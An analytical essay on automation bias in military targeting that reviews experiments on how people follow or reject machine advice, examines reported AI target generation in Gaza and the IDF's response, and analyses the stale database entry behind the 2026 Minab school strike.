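*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, that was said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough detail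 to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice, the paper's statistical model gives about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the gap, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77 per cent of the aircraft during practice, against 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, but the gap remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

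In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found far more deference. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people at a university and then with 423 online, and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and then they chose again and decided whether to fire a missile.

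When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. An accuracy of 41 per cent is worse than guessing, which was possible because participants' first answers were usually right, so a random reversal was more likely to introduce an error than to correct one. The robot had introduced itself as fallible. It made little difference whether it had a humanoid body or was a machine that displayed its verdict in a text box.

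The results probably differ from West Point's because the cadets could check the advice against the aircraft in front of them. Holbrook and colleagues removed the evidence before the robot spoke, so their participants had only a memory of a symbol. Initial confidence also mattered. In the first experiment, it averaged 66 out of 100 among participants who stood by their answer and 49 among those who gave way. If this explanation is right, the West Point result is a better guide to operators with a clear live picture, and Holbrook's is a better guide to those who see a blurred image or only a symbol, as the Patriot crews did.

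People can still miss a machine's errors when the evidence is in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The radiologists were doing a familiar task and could see the image, but the image needed interpretation and the early suggestions had given them reason to trust the machine.

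Current language models can have a similar effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used an advanced language model for diagnosis showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong.

All of these experiments measured errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine did not flag it, may be more dangerous after a commander has approved an attack. If a family arrives and the display still marks the warehouse as a valid target, the operator gets no new recommendation to question. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested both errors in a simulated flight task. Participants with a reliable but imperfect monitoring aid missed events that it failed to report, and did worse at monitoring than participants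 without one. They also followed the aid's wrong directions when instruments that were always accurate contradicted it.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most background. A short introductory course could therefore leave an operator more trusting of AI than no course at all, although the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not test a course.

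### Rejecting a machine that is right

Psychologists call the opposite error algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) observed that people often choose human forecasters over better algorithms, and that researchers knew very little about when or why. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported that people preferred algorithmic to human judgment. Both can be true of different tasks, which is a reason to be careful about applying results from forecasting or mammograms to targeting.

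Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The figure is probably too high. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, close to the 524 expected if every easy round with AI advice counted, which suggests that the total includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer was counted as rejecting the advice. Some aversion to AI advice may well remain, but the experiment does not show that it was many times more common than automation bias.

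A stronger example is an Australian study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues. The researchers showed officer cadets video clips of a person approaching or walking past a comrade, and asked them to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips carried correct or incorrect labels of the kind that image-recognition software produces, and others carried none. The first round had 54 participants. The researchers then darkened and blurred the clips, expecting people to rely more on the labels, and tested another 27. The labels made no significant difference in either round.

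Correct labels did not prevent wrong shots, even though wrong labels did not appear to cause them. In one set of clips the person carried either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. For a person in military clothing, the researchers used a model to estimate the chance of a correct decision at 94 per cent with the rifle and 32 per cent with the camera, so about two-thirds of participants would have shot someone holding a camera. In the blurred clips the figure was 80 per cent. Participants were very confident even when they were wrong.

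The Australian samples were too small to rule out a real effect. In the blurred rifle clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with no label, and even that difference was not statistically significant.

Other military studies also found that people were wary of relying on the machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, and none described following it blindly. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a count of decisions, because people do not always know what influenced them.

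Algorithm aversion may be the safer error when the software recommends an attack, but it can also make an operator dismiss a correct warning that civilians have arrived. Before Iran Air Flight 655 was shot down, the crew overlooked the correct altitude recorded by the Aegis system. Kahn and colleagues cite the incident as a case of algorithm aversion, but they wrongly say that Aegis had correctly identified the airliner.

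### Students and simulated deaths

The choice of participants seems to affect the results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where people earn more by working fast and have no stake in the answer. Studies of experts doing realistic versions of their own work found weaker bias or none. The radiologists are a serious exception, so expertise cannot fully explain the difference.

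Cadets are closer to real operators than online workers are, but they differ from a tired crew in a long war. The West Point cadets answered a survey that took about 12 minutes, for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of a course. Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. Fear of killing a family could make a real operator check a target more carefully than a volunteer would, while exhaustion or incoming fire could make the operator check less carefully. The Israeli experiments have the best participants, but they do not settle what reviewers do when they have only seconds for each target, as journalists have reported from Gaza.

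Another gap, more important for stopping attacks, is that almost all of these participants judged a scene once and then decided whether to begin an attack. They had not already approved it, briefed a commander and watched the weapon leave. The crew at Grdelica fired a second time partly because the pilot still felt bound to accomplish the mission, and an experiment that starts with a fresh decision cannot measure that pressure. Cummings and Guerlain's participants supervised missiles already in flight, but that experiment was mainly about workload. In a better test, experienced crews would approve a strike, and researchers would then stage a change at a random moment in the flight and record how many seconds each step of the response took.

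### When most alarms are false

If people are bad at watching for rare events, an obvious solution is to have software watch and sound an alarm. Suppose that circumstances really change in one attack in 200. The alarm catches 90 per cent of those changes, but it also sounds in 5 per cent of attacks in which nothing has changed. Over 4,000 attacks, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
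|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances changed | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Nothing changed | 199 | 3,781 | 3,980 |
| Total | 217 | 3,783 | 4,000 |

Only 18 of the 217 alarms are real, or about one in 12. In general, the share of real alarms is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of attacks in which circumstances change, d is the share of changes that the alarm catches, and f is the share of unchanged attacks in which it sounds anyway. The alarm is a good one by ordinary standards. Most of its warnings are false because unchanged attacks outnumber changed ones by 199 to 1.

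A crew that carries out 20 attacks a month would get roughly one alarm a month and wait about 11 months, on average, for the first real one. There is a 35 per cent chance that its first 12 alarms would all be false. False alarms do not always destroy trust. Cummings and colleagues report that soldiers relied completely on Patriot in 2003 although its radar could show false targets. But a Patriot crew that ignored a real warning might be killed, whereas a crew that ignores a warning about civilians is not itself in danger. Its members might naturally look less carefully with each alarm, much as Mackworth's observers may have become reluctant to report a signal as they learned how rare signals were. If they came to act on only half of the real alarms, the system would catch 45 per cent of changes instead of 90.

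Experience would also teach the crew to assume that nothing has changed when no alarm sounds. The chance of a change is then only about 1 in 1,900, so looking at the picture seems pointless. But the alarm misses two of the 20 changes, and the crew can catch those only if someone is still looking.

An alarm that is wrong 11 times out of 12 can still be worth acting on. If H is the harm prevented by stopping an attack when circumstances have changed, and C is the loss from stopping one when they haven't, the crew should stop at every alarm as long as H is more than about 11 times C. C is close to zero for a loitering munition that can circle again and much higher for a glide bomb, so an alarm that works well with the munition may be widely ignored with the bomb.

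Reducing false alarms increases trust more than catching the few changes the software still misses. If the software caught every change, one in 11 alarms would be real instead of one in 12. If it gave an alarm in only 0.5 per cent of unchanged attacks, nearly half would be real. But designers usually reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before an alarm sounds, which makes the software miss more real changes. They need better sensors or a second source of information to reduce both false alarms and missed changes.

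### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Shorter watches and regular breaks have the longest record as remedies for declining vigilance. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour's rest or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. The 2025 review of vigilance also describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. These experiments used simple laboratory tasks, but the finding has held up well enough for armed forces to act on it. Much of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, so changing operators every four hours would do little to prevent it. Operators should also change between attacks, because someone who takes over during a missile's flight must first come to understand the scene.

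In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, automatic cues did not improve detection when participants were alert. When participants were tired, their detection with the cues did not get worse, but they became more confident in their false alarms, so a tired operator's confidence is a poor reason to skip a check.

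Practice with planted errors has good indirect support. According to the National Academies' review, several experiments found that people who trained with frequent signals later detected more of them, even when signals became rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Trainees may learn not to check software that is always right, as the radiologists did from the first ten mammograms. Instructors could stage civilians, surrenders and false labels far more often than crews will meet them in war. Staging them during live attacks would be riskier, because an operator might mistake a real family for part of a drill.

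Judging first did not protect Holbrook's participants, who all committed to an answer before the robot spoke. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study of planning healthy meals in which requiring people to think before seeing the machine's advice reduced over-reliance, and they suggest trying this with graver decisions. The first judgment could still be useful if the procedure treats disagreement as a reason to get more evidence. Another look from a different angle might add information, but asking the same uncertain person to choose again does not.

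Explanations change how much people trust a system, but they don't necessarily help people find its errors. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the gap between the software and the human officers, and the abstract reports more thoughtful evaluation. This helps if the software is right, but the added detail could make a bad strike easier to approve if the software is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that designs work best when they prompt people to verify an output independently, and that simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

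The amount of detail is also hard to get right. Cummings and colleagues describe two displays for matching missiles to missions. Military users found that the detailed one caused too much work and the graphical one left out too much for them to understand the problem. The most useful details for someone who may have to stop an attack are probably those that can go out of date, such as when a sensor last detected the target.

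Showing the machine's uncertainty has produced mixed results. Kahn and colleagues described some advisers as thoroughly tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials with the "tested" advisers and 4.6 per cent with the others, while the public hardly distinguished between them. But the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so the label did not predict its accuracy. Cadets evidently pay attention to such labels, but this will help them only if the labels are accurate. A crew whose alarm displayed "1 in 12" would at least know what to expect, and might not lose trust in it after the first few false alarms.

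Second reviewers have the least direct evidence behind them, and their value depends on whether they reach their own view. If each reviewer alone would approve 18 per cent of wrong recommendations, the rate at which the public followed wrong advice in the aircraft task, two independent reviewers would both approve about 3 per cent. If the second reviewer instead copied the first in half of cases, the figure would rise to nearly 11 per cent. Such copying is a realistic worry because participants in the aircraft task changed their answers almost as often for a human analyst as for an AI. The second reviewer should therefore decide before hearing the first one's answer, preferably from a different image.

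## Israel's use of AI target lists in Gaza

During the war in Gaza, Israeli officers had to judge recommendations from software, and nobody outside the army can check which recommendations were wrong. The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. Ben Daniel (2026) reports in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that the air force had struck 1,500 targets after about 48 hours. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why it had not struck 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000.

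Software helped produce the additional targets. Most of what the public knows about how people checked them comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. The Israeli military rejects the investigation's central claims.

### From a name or a building to a strike

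The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender rates people. Where's Daddy? tracks the phones of people the army has already marked and alerts an officer when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this tracking function but could not confirm other technical details.

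Abraham's sources said that Lavender analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses a method called positive unlabeled learning. Engineers give the software data on people the army already suspects and on a much larger population that nobody has labelled. The software finds characteristics that the suspects share and looks for them in everyone else.

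In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggested characteristics a machine could use to identify militants, including being in a chat group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. But people fleeing bombs also change phones and addresses, so those changes may distinguish militants less well once a war has begun.

Officers set the rating above which a person became a target, and they lowered it when they ran short of targets. Abraham's sources reported that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that this figure was the peak and that the total depended on the rating the army chose.

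Officers could then add a marked person's name to the Where's Daddy? system. One source added about 1,200 names on their own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. After an alert, officers compared an estimate of the number of civilians in the house with a fixed limit. Two sources put the limit for a junior militant at 15 or 20 civilians in the first weeks. If the estimate was within the limit, the air force could bomb the house.

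The process for the Gospel was similar, according to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023. Each building had a file stating how many civilians an attack would probably kill. Under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", officers could attack any target with an estimate of five or fewer civilian deaths. A former intelligence officer said a person looked at every target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it.

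### What a 20-second check could catch

B. spent about 20 seconds checking that each person Lavender had marked was a man. The army assumed that any woman it marked was a mistake, because Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings. The 20-second figure comes from B. alone, but other sources also said that confirming the target was male was the only check required for junior militants before the estimate of civilian harm.

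An officer could tell from the voice on the phone if a target had given it to his wife. If the target had given it to his son or brother, the officer would still hear a man and approve the strike, and might have no way of recognising from the voice that the phone had changed hands. B. said that such handovers caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

Lavender's reported error rate of 10 per cent comes from a check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that the software had correctly linked 90 per cent of them to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence, Abraham's sources said. If that error rate held for all 37,000 people marked, Lavender was wrong about roughly 3,700 of them. The real number could be higher, since lowering the threshold for marking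 someone generally adds weaker matches.

The sample also measured only whether people belonged to Hamas, not whether they would be at home when a bomb fell. If, for example, one in five correctly identified targets had left by then, 72 per cent of strikes (0.9 × 0.8) would hit a house with the intended militant inside.

One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. B. reported doing dozens of reviews a day. Fifty would take 17 minutes at 20 seconds each, or a full working day at ten minutes each. Reviewing the whole list that slowly would take about 6,200 hours, or eight working days for 100 people, and the army's target division employs hundreds. These people had other work, and ten minutes may be too little to establish that someone is a fighter. Still, the 20-second review seems to have been mostly a choice about how much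 attention a junior target deserved. Another of Abraham's sources defended that choice, arguing that in war it was not worth an officer's time to verify a junior militant.

B. also thought the software had an advantage over people. Everyone in the unit had lost somebody on 7 October, and B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief can distort judgment, so this is a serious argument about whom to suspect. But it does not cover what happens after the software has rated someone, when a rating based on yesterday's phone data can be as wrong as a decision made in anger. A reviewer who has only the rating and the person's voice can check very little, like the participants in Holbrook's drone experiment.

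### Seven hours between the alert and the bomb

One of Abraham's sources described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., and officers later learned that he had already moved to another house with his family. Two other families with children were in the bombed building. Three sources had witnessed a strike on a family home that went ahead without the target there because nobody had checked again in real time. Officers don't seem to have rechecked consistently, since one source said they sometimes confirmed the location again and sometimes relied on the target having been there in the last few hours.

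Some evidence of absent targets does not depend on these officers. +972 Magazine cites an Amnesty International investigation of a strike that killed 40 people on 10 October 2023, when it hit an apartment building in Gaza City's Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood. A Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was not there at the time. Where's Daddy? may not have been used in that attack.

In the warehouse example, the crew had 40 seconds to notice a family and turn a missile away. By 3 a.m. in Gaza, the officers had already had up to seven hours, and they could still have stopped the attack by messaging the aircraft's crew at any point before the bomb was released. They probably had plenty of time, but they had no information that the man had left and that other families were inside.

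The more often people move, the sooner an alert that a target is at home becomes unreliable. Suppose, as an invented example, that one target in 20 leaves home in any given hour. An hour after the alert, 95 per cent will still be there, but only about 70 per cent will be after seven hours. Actual rates may be lower at night or higher when bombs are falling nearby. An army with tracking data could measure them and let each alert expire unless a new reading confirmed it. It could also set its system to send an alert when the target's phone leaves the house.

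Neither measure would be enough alone. A target can leave his phone at home or lose the signal in a tunnel, and his location doesn't change when neighbours come to shelter in his house. Human Rights Watch concludes that phone data cannot reliably show that a particular person is in a particular place. A new reading from the same phone also wouldn't show that the target had handed it to his brother, who may still be in the house with it. Someone would have to look at the building or use another source of information.

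In earlier wars, according to +972 Magazine's sources, the Israeli army spent two to three hours emptying a high-rise before destroying it. Staff phoned the residents, the air force fired warning missiles, and officers used drone footage to confirm that people were leaving. Warnings would defeat the purpose of an attack meant to kill one resident, because he would leave too, but the drone footage could have been useful without them.

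Rechecking a target does little when the army never had an exact location. *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call republished by AURDIP, drew on 15 officers from Military Intelligence and the Shin Bet security service. It reports that the army bombarded residential areas when it did not know exactly where Hamas commanders were hiding underground. In such cases, an officer has no single house to recheck and would have to watch the whole area for civilians.

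### How an occupant count goes out of date

Abraham's sources said that in previous wars intelligence staff spent a lot of time verifying how many people were in a house before a strike. In this war, they largely relied on a calculation. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* explains that the military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared the number of active phones in each with the number before the war. It then assumed that people had left every building in a sector at the same rate:

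E = N × (A / A₀)

where E is the estimated number of people in the building, N is the number who lived there before the war, A is the number of phones now active in the sector and A₀ is the number before the war. If half the phones have gone, a house that had ten residents counts as holding five.

If a sector had ten such houses, 50 of the 100 residents might leave and the other 50 might crowd into two houses that seem safer, with 25 in each. The formula would give five people for every house. The total of 50 would be correct, but the estimate would be wrong for all ten houses. Under a limit of five civilian deaths, officers could approve a strike on either of the crowded houses. One source told Abraham of a similar case, in which the army bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding there together.

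Updating the phone count every minute would not improve the estimate. Gaza had about 1,041,000 mobile subscriptions before the war, or nearly 1,700 per sector on average. When a family moves to a neighbour's house in the same sector, the count stays the same. When the electricity fails and phones run out of power, the software may register departures although nobody has left. According to Just Security, nobody outside the military knows whether the calculation allows for young children, elderly people and people with disabilities, who may not carry phones. Comparing the count with pre-war use partly corrects for this, but only if people without phones leave at the same rate as everyone else, which is probably not true of those who have difficulty walking.

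The pre-war figures may also have been old. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data, apparently published by mistake, in the source code of the military's evacuation website. The population figures in the data matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used the data for.

The sources disagree about how well officers knew who was inside targeted homes. In November 2023 a source told +972 Magazine that the army knew "exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home". B. later told Abraham that in the first week officers did not really count people, because they could not tell whether those people were at home. The accounts may describe different targets or periods, or an estimate may have been mistaken for a count because it appeared as a number in a file.

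Just Security argues that Israel's method broke the duty to take feasible precautions, because drones and cameras could observe any building in Gaza within minutes or even seconds. It expects the military to reply that getting better information was not feasible early in the war. It accepts that this may be true in many cases, but rejects it as a general excuse for skipping the check.

The army's figure of 15,000 targets in 35 days, about 430 a day or 18 an hour, gives some idea of what checking would have required. If strikes came at an even pace, watching each target for the half-hour before it was hit would take about nine live video feeds at a time. But B. said that the air force would bomb all the marked houses at 5 a.m., and watching 100 houses before a simultaneous attack would take 100 feeds. Spreading the attacks over the day would have made them easier to check, although marked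 people may be less likely to be at home by day. The pace also changed, and OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported 3,500 air force targets in the first two weeks of December, about 250 a day. Many targets were not homes, so these figures overstate the number of households to watch.

An Israeli commission examined the 2002 assassination of the Hamas leader Salah Shehade, which killed 14 bystanders by Just Security's count. It concluded that the attack might not have gone ahead if the military had devoted enough resources to examining the expected harm to civilians.

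Abraham's sources said that in this war the army stopped checking how many civilians had died in strikes on junior militants, or even whether the target had been killed. This saved time but kept officers from learning which estimates had been wrong. If the software had estimated that a crowded house held only five people, no one would have discovered the error and corrected the next estimate.

### Approval without new information

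The officers' accounts of strikes on junior militants fit into the six steps as follows.

| Step | What the officers described |
|---|---|
| A sensor registers the change | Software tracks a phone; nobody watches the house to count its occupants |
| The information reaches the operator | An alert comes when the target arrives; news of a departure may not come at all |
| The operator understands it | A male voice seems to confirm the target; an occupant estimate looks like a count |
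| Someone with authority decides | People approve strikes under a preset limit on civilian deaths |
| The command reaches the weapon | Before release, a message to the aircrew could stop the strike |
| The weapon can still obey | Not after release, because the bombs are unguided |

Three of Abraham's sources said that the army used only unguided bombs against junior militants, to save more expensive weapons. Once such a bomb was released, the army could no longer stop the attack. Mistakes were also more harmful, because the bomb could bring down the whole house.

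A person could approve every strike in this process and still have little chance of noticing a change, because they had the same phone data and occupant estimate that made the house a target. Ben Daniel writes that when officers approve targets in seconds, we learn "remarkably little about who is being killed" from a human signature.

### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) gives a very different description in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, last updated in October 2026. It calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and denies that it is a list of people eligible for attack. It says that the Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to examine, and that neither tool may be the only basis for identifying a target. The IDF believes that the tools make analysts better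 informed and reduce errors.

The IDF says that an analyst must independently examine each suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander then decides whether to attack. It says its procedures require an individual assessment of each strike's military advantage and expected civilian harm, using "all reasonably available information", and prohibit strikes on a whole category of targets without such assessments. Space War quotes an IDF spokesman, Shoshani, as saying that every target needs approval from both an intelligence officer and a field commander.

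The military told Abraham that it does not attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The IDF does not promise, in this statement or in its longer account, to call off a strike whenever civilians come into view. The longer account requires precautions and a proportionality assessment between a target's approval and the strike. But it does not set a maximum age for the information, require anyone to look at the building shortly before weapon release, or explain how a crew would stop an approved attack. An officer could follow every rule the IDF describes and still rely on an occupant estimate from several hours earlier if nothing better was reasonably available.

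Some of the apparent disagreement is about wording. A database becomes a list of candidates once somebody sorts it by rating and sets a threshold. In a 2023 presentation that Human Rights Watch examined, the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". That description is hard to reconcile with a simple filing system, but it is compatible with the IDF's statement that people make the final decision. Abraham's sources also describe human approval, and they agree with the IDF that Hamas places military assets among civilians.

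"Individual assessment" can also have two meanings. It can mean that software calculates a separate number for every house, even if nobody has looked at any of them, or that a person weighs the facts of each strike. If the IDF means the second, its account conflicts with that of the officers who described one fixed limit for all junior militants.

The IDF and the officers also disagree about whether an analyst independently verified each person Lavender marked. The IDF describes what its regulations require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war, so both accounts could be sincere if practice departed from the rules. But the officers said the army had authorised them to skip independent verification, and the IDF denies that its rules allow this.

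Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) treats the Gospel as a tool that combines reports and points to places connected with a suspect. It suggests that the systems could be a useful start if enough analysts investigated every recommendation. On that view, the software could match the IDF's description and still contribute to unlawful strikes if officers skipped the investigation. The researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak go further in *"Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system"* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org. They conclude that Lavender itself violates international humanitarian law.

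### What the witnesses could see

No public record links particular Lavender ratings to particular strikes, and Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used the tools. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, finds that the evidence suggests more concern for speed than accuracy, but cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the systems. Much of the coverage also relies on the same few witnesses. According to Fortune (2024), +972 shared its accounts with the Guardian, so the two outlets' reports are not fully independent.

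Abraham's sources differ on how long the practice lasted. One said mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Others said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war and later extended home tracking to everyone Lavender marked. The number of strikes that followed the 20-second procedure could therefore be far below 37,000. Sources said that by the time of the investigation in April 2024, the army had stopped generating large numbers of junior targets for attacks on homes.

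More officers have since spoken in *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026) present the film as testimony from those responsible for killing civilians. Its central allegation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims*, is that civilian casualties were built into targeting decisions.

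Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, questions whether the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, argues that they saw only part of the process, because a commander made the decision using intelligence and estimates of civilian harm. This objection is fair, since an intelligence officer who spent 20 seconds on a name might not know that someone else later studied drone footage of the house, or that a commander refused the strike.

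The objection is weaker against the account of the 3 a.m. bombing. If that account is accurate, either nobody made a later check or the check failed to reveal that the target had gone and two other families were inside. The account does not show how often this happened. The military could provide better evidence by publishing, for a random sample of strikes on homes, when someone last confirmed the target's location, when someone last looked at the building, and when the aircraft released the bomb.

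## The Minab school strike, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the strike came at around 10.45 in the morning, during classes. The building had once stood inside a naval base, and American records still treated it as part of one, which had been wrong for more than nine years. The information was much older than in Gaza, where officers bombed a house up to seven hours after an alert that their target was at home.

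A preliminary American inquiry found in March that US forces were responsible for the strike. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* points out that this was largely expected, because no other country in the war uses Tomahawks. President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran, but by June he was saying that "mistakes are made".

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156, which Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) itemises as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths in wars, counts at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. Just Security gives at least 165 dead, and Iranian officials told The New York Times at least 175. Iranian state media gives the highest figure, 168 children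 and 14 adults. The prosecutor's count is probably the most reliable because it is late and itemised. By that count, 73 of the dead pupils were boys, so the usual press description, "girls' school", is misleading.

### From naval base to school

The base belongs to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces with its own navy. Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base in a single compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) found that between February and September 2016 an inner wall went up to separate the two, and the school got its own entrance without a security post. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation of the strike,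 reports that a satellite image from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch, playground markings and the rows where pupils line up for assembly.

People disagree about how obvious these signs were. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, drew on former military officials and called the changes in the images subtle, while a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school was "clearly identifiable". A new wall on a military base could have many purposes, and a football pitch could be for soldiers. Playground markings are harder to explain on a base, and the school also appeared in Iranian business listings. Anyone who compared the images from 2013 and 2018 had good reason to ask what the building was now used for.

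### How the correction got lost

An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. That tool had no link to the official database from which the armed forces develop targets, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The official database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. An automated replacement is years behind schedule. Analysts reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody updated its entry. As early as the mid-2010s, some American target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

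US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, then turned the entry into coordinates. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times finding that Central Command officers used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon body that oversees the database. The preliminary inquiry did not explain why nobody had double-checked the data.

There were several chances to notice the change. Former officials told Albergotti that military lawyers scrutinise lists of fixed targets, and that reviewers normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. An optional procedure called target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether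 it vetted them. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

In July 2026 CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed explicit warnings about their intelligence. Databases had flagged information on possible Iranian targets as severely out of date, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders bypassed the flags for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab adds that the alerts were part of the platform on which staff develop targets, and that they called for someone to verify the information again. If this is right, the commanders knew that their records might be wrong, even if they did not know about the school.

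After launch, the missiles flew to their programmed coordinates. Operators can redirect some Tomahawks in flight, but nobody had new information to send. The pupils had presumably arrived that morning, so a new image of the site might have shown them in the yard, and a strike before dawn would have hit an empty building.

The accounts place the failure at different steps:

| Account | What went wrong | Step that failed |
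|---|---|---|
| Preliminary inquiry, in The New York Times, March | Officers built coordinates from old data without a second check | The information reaches the operator |
| Former officials, in Albergotti, March | Analysts missed the changes, or did not add the school to the database | The operator understands it, or the information reaches the operator |
| Los Angeles Times, in The Decoder | An analyst's note stayed in an unconnected tool | The information reaches the operator |
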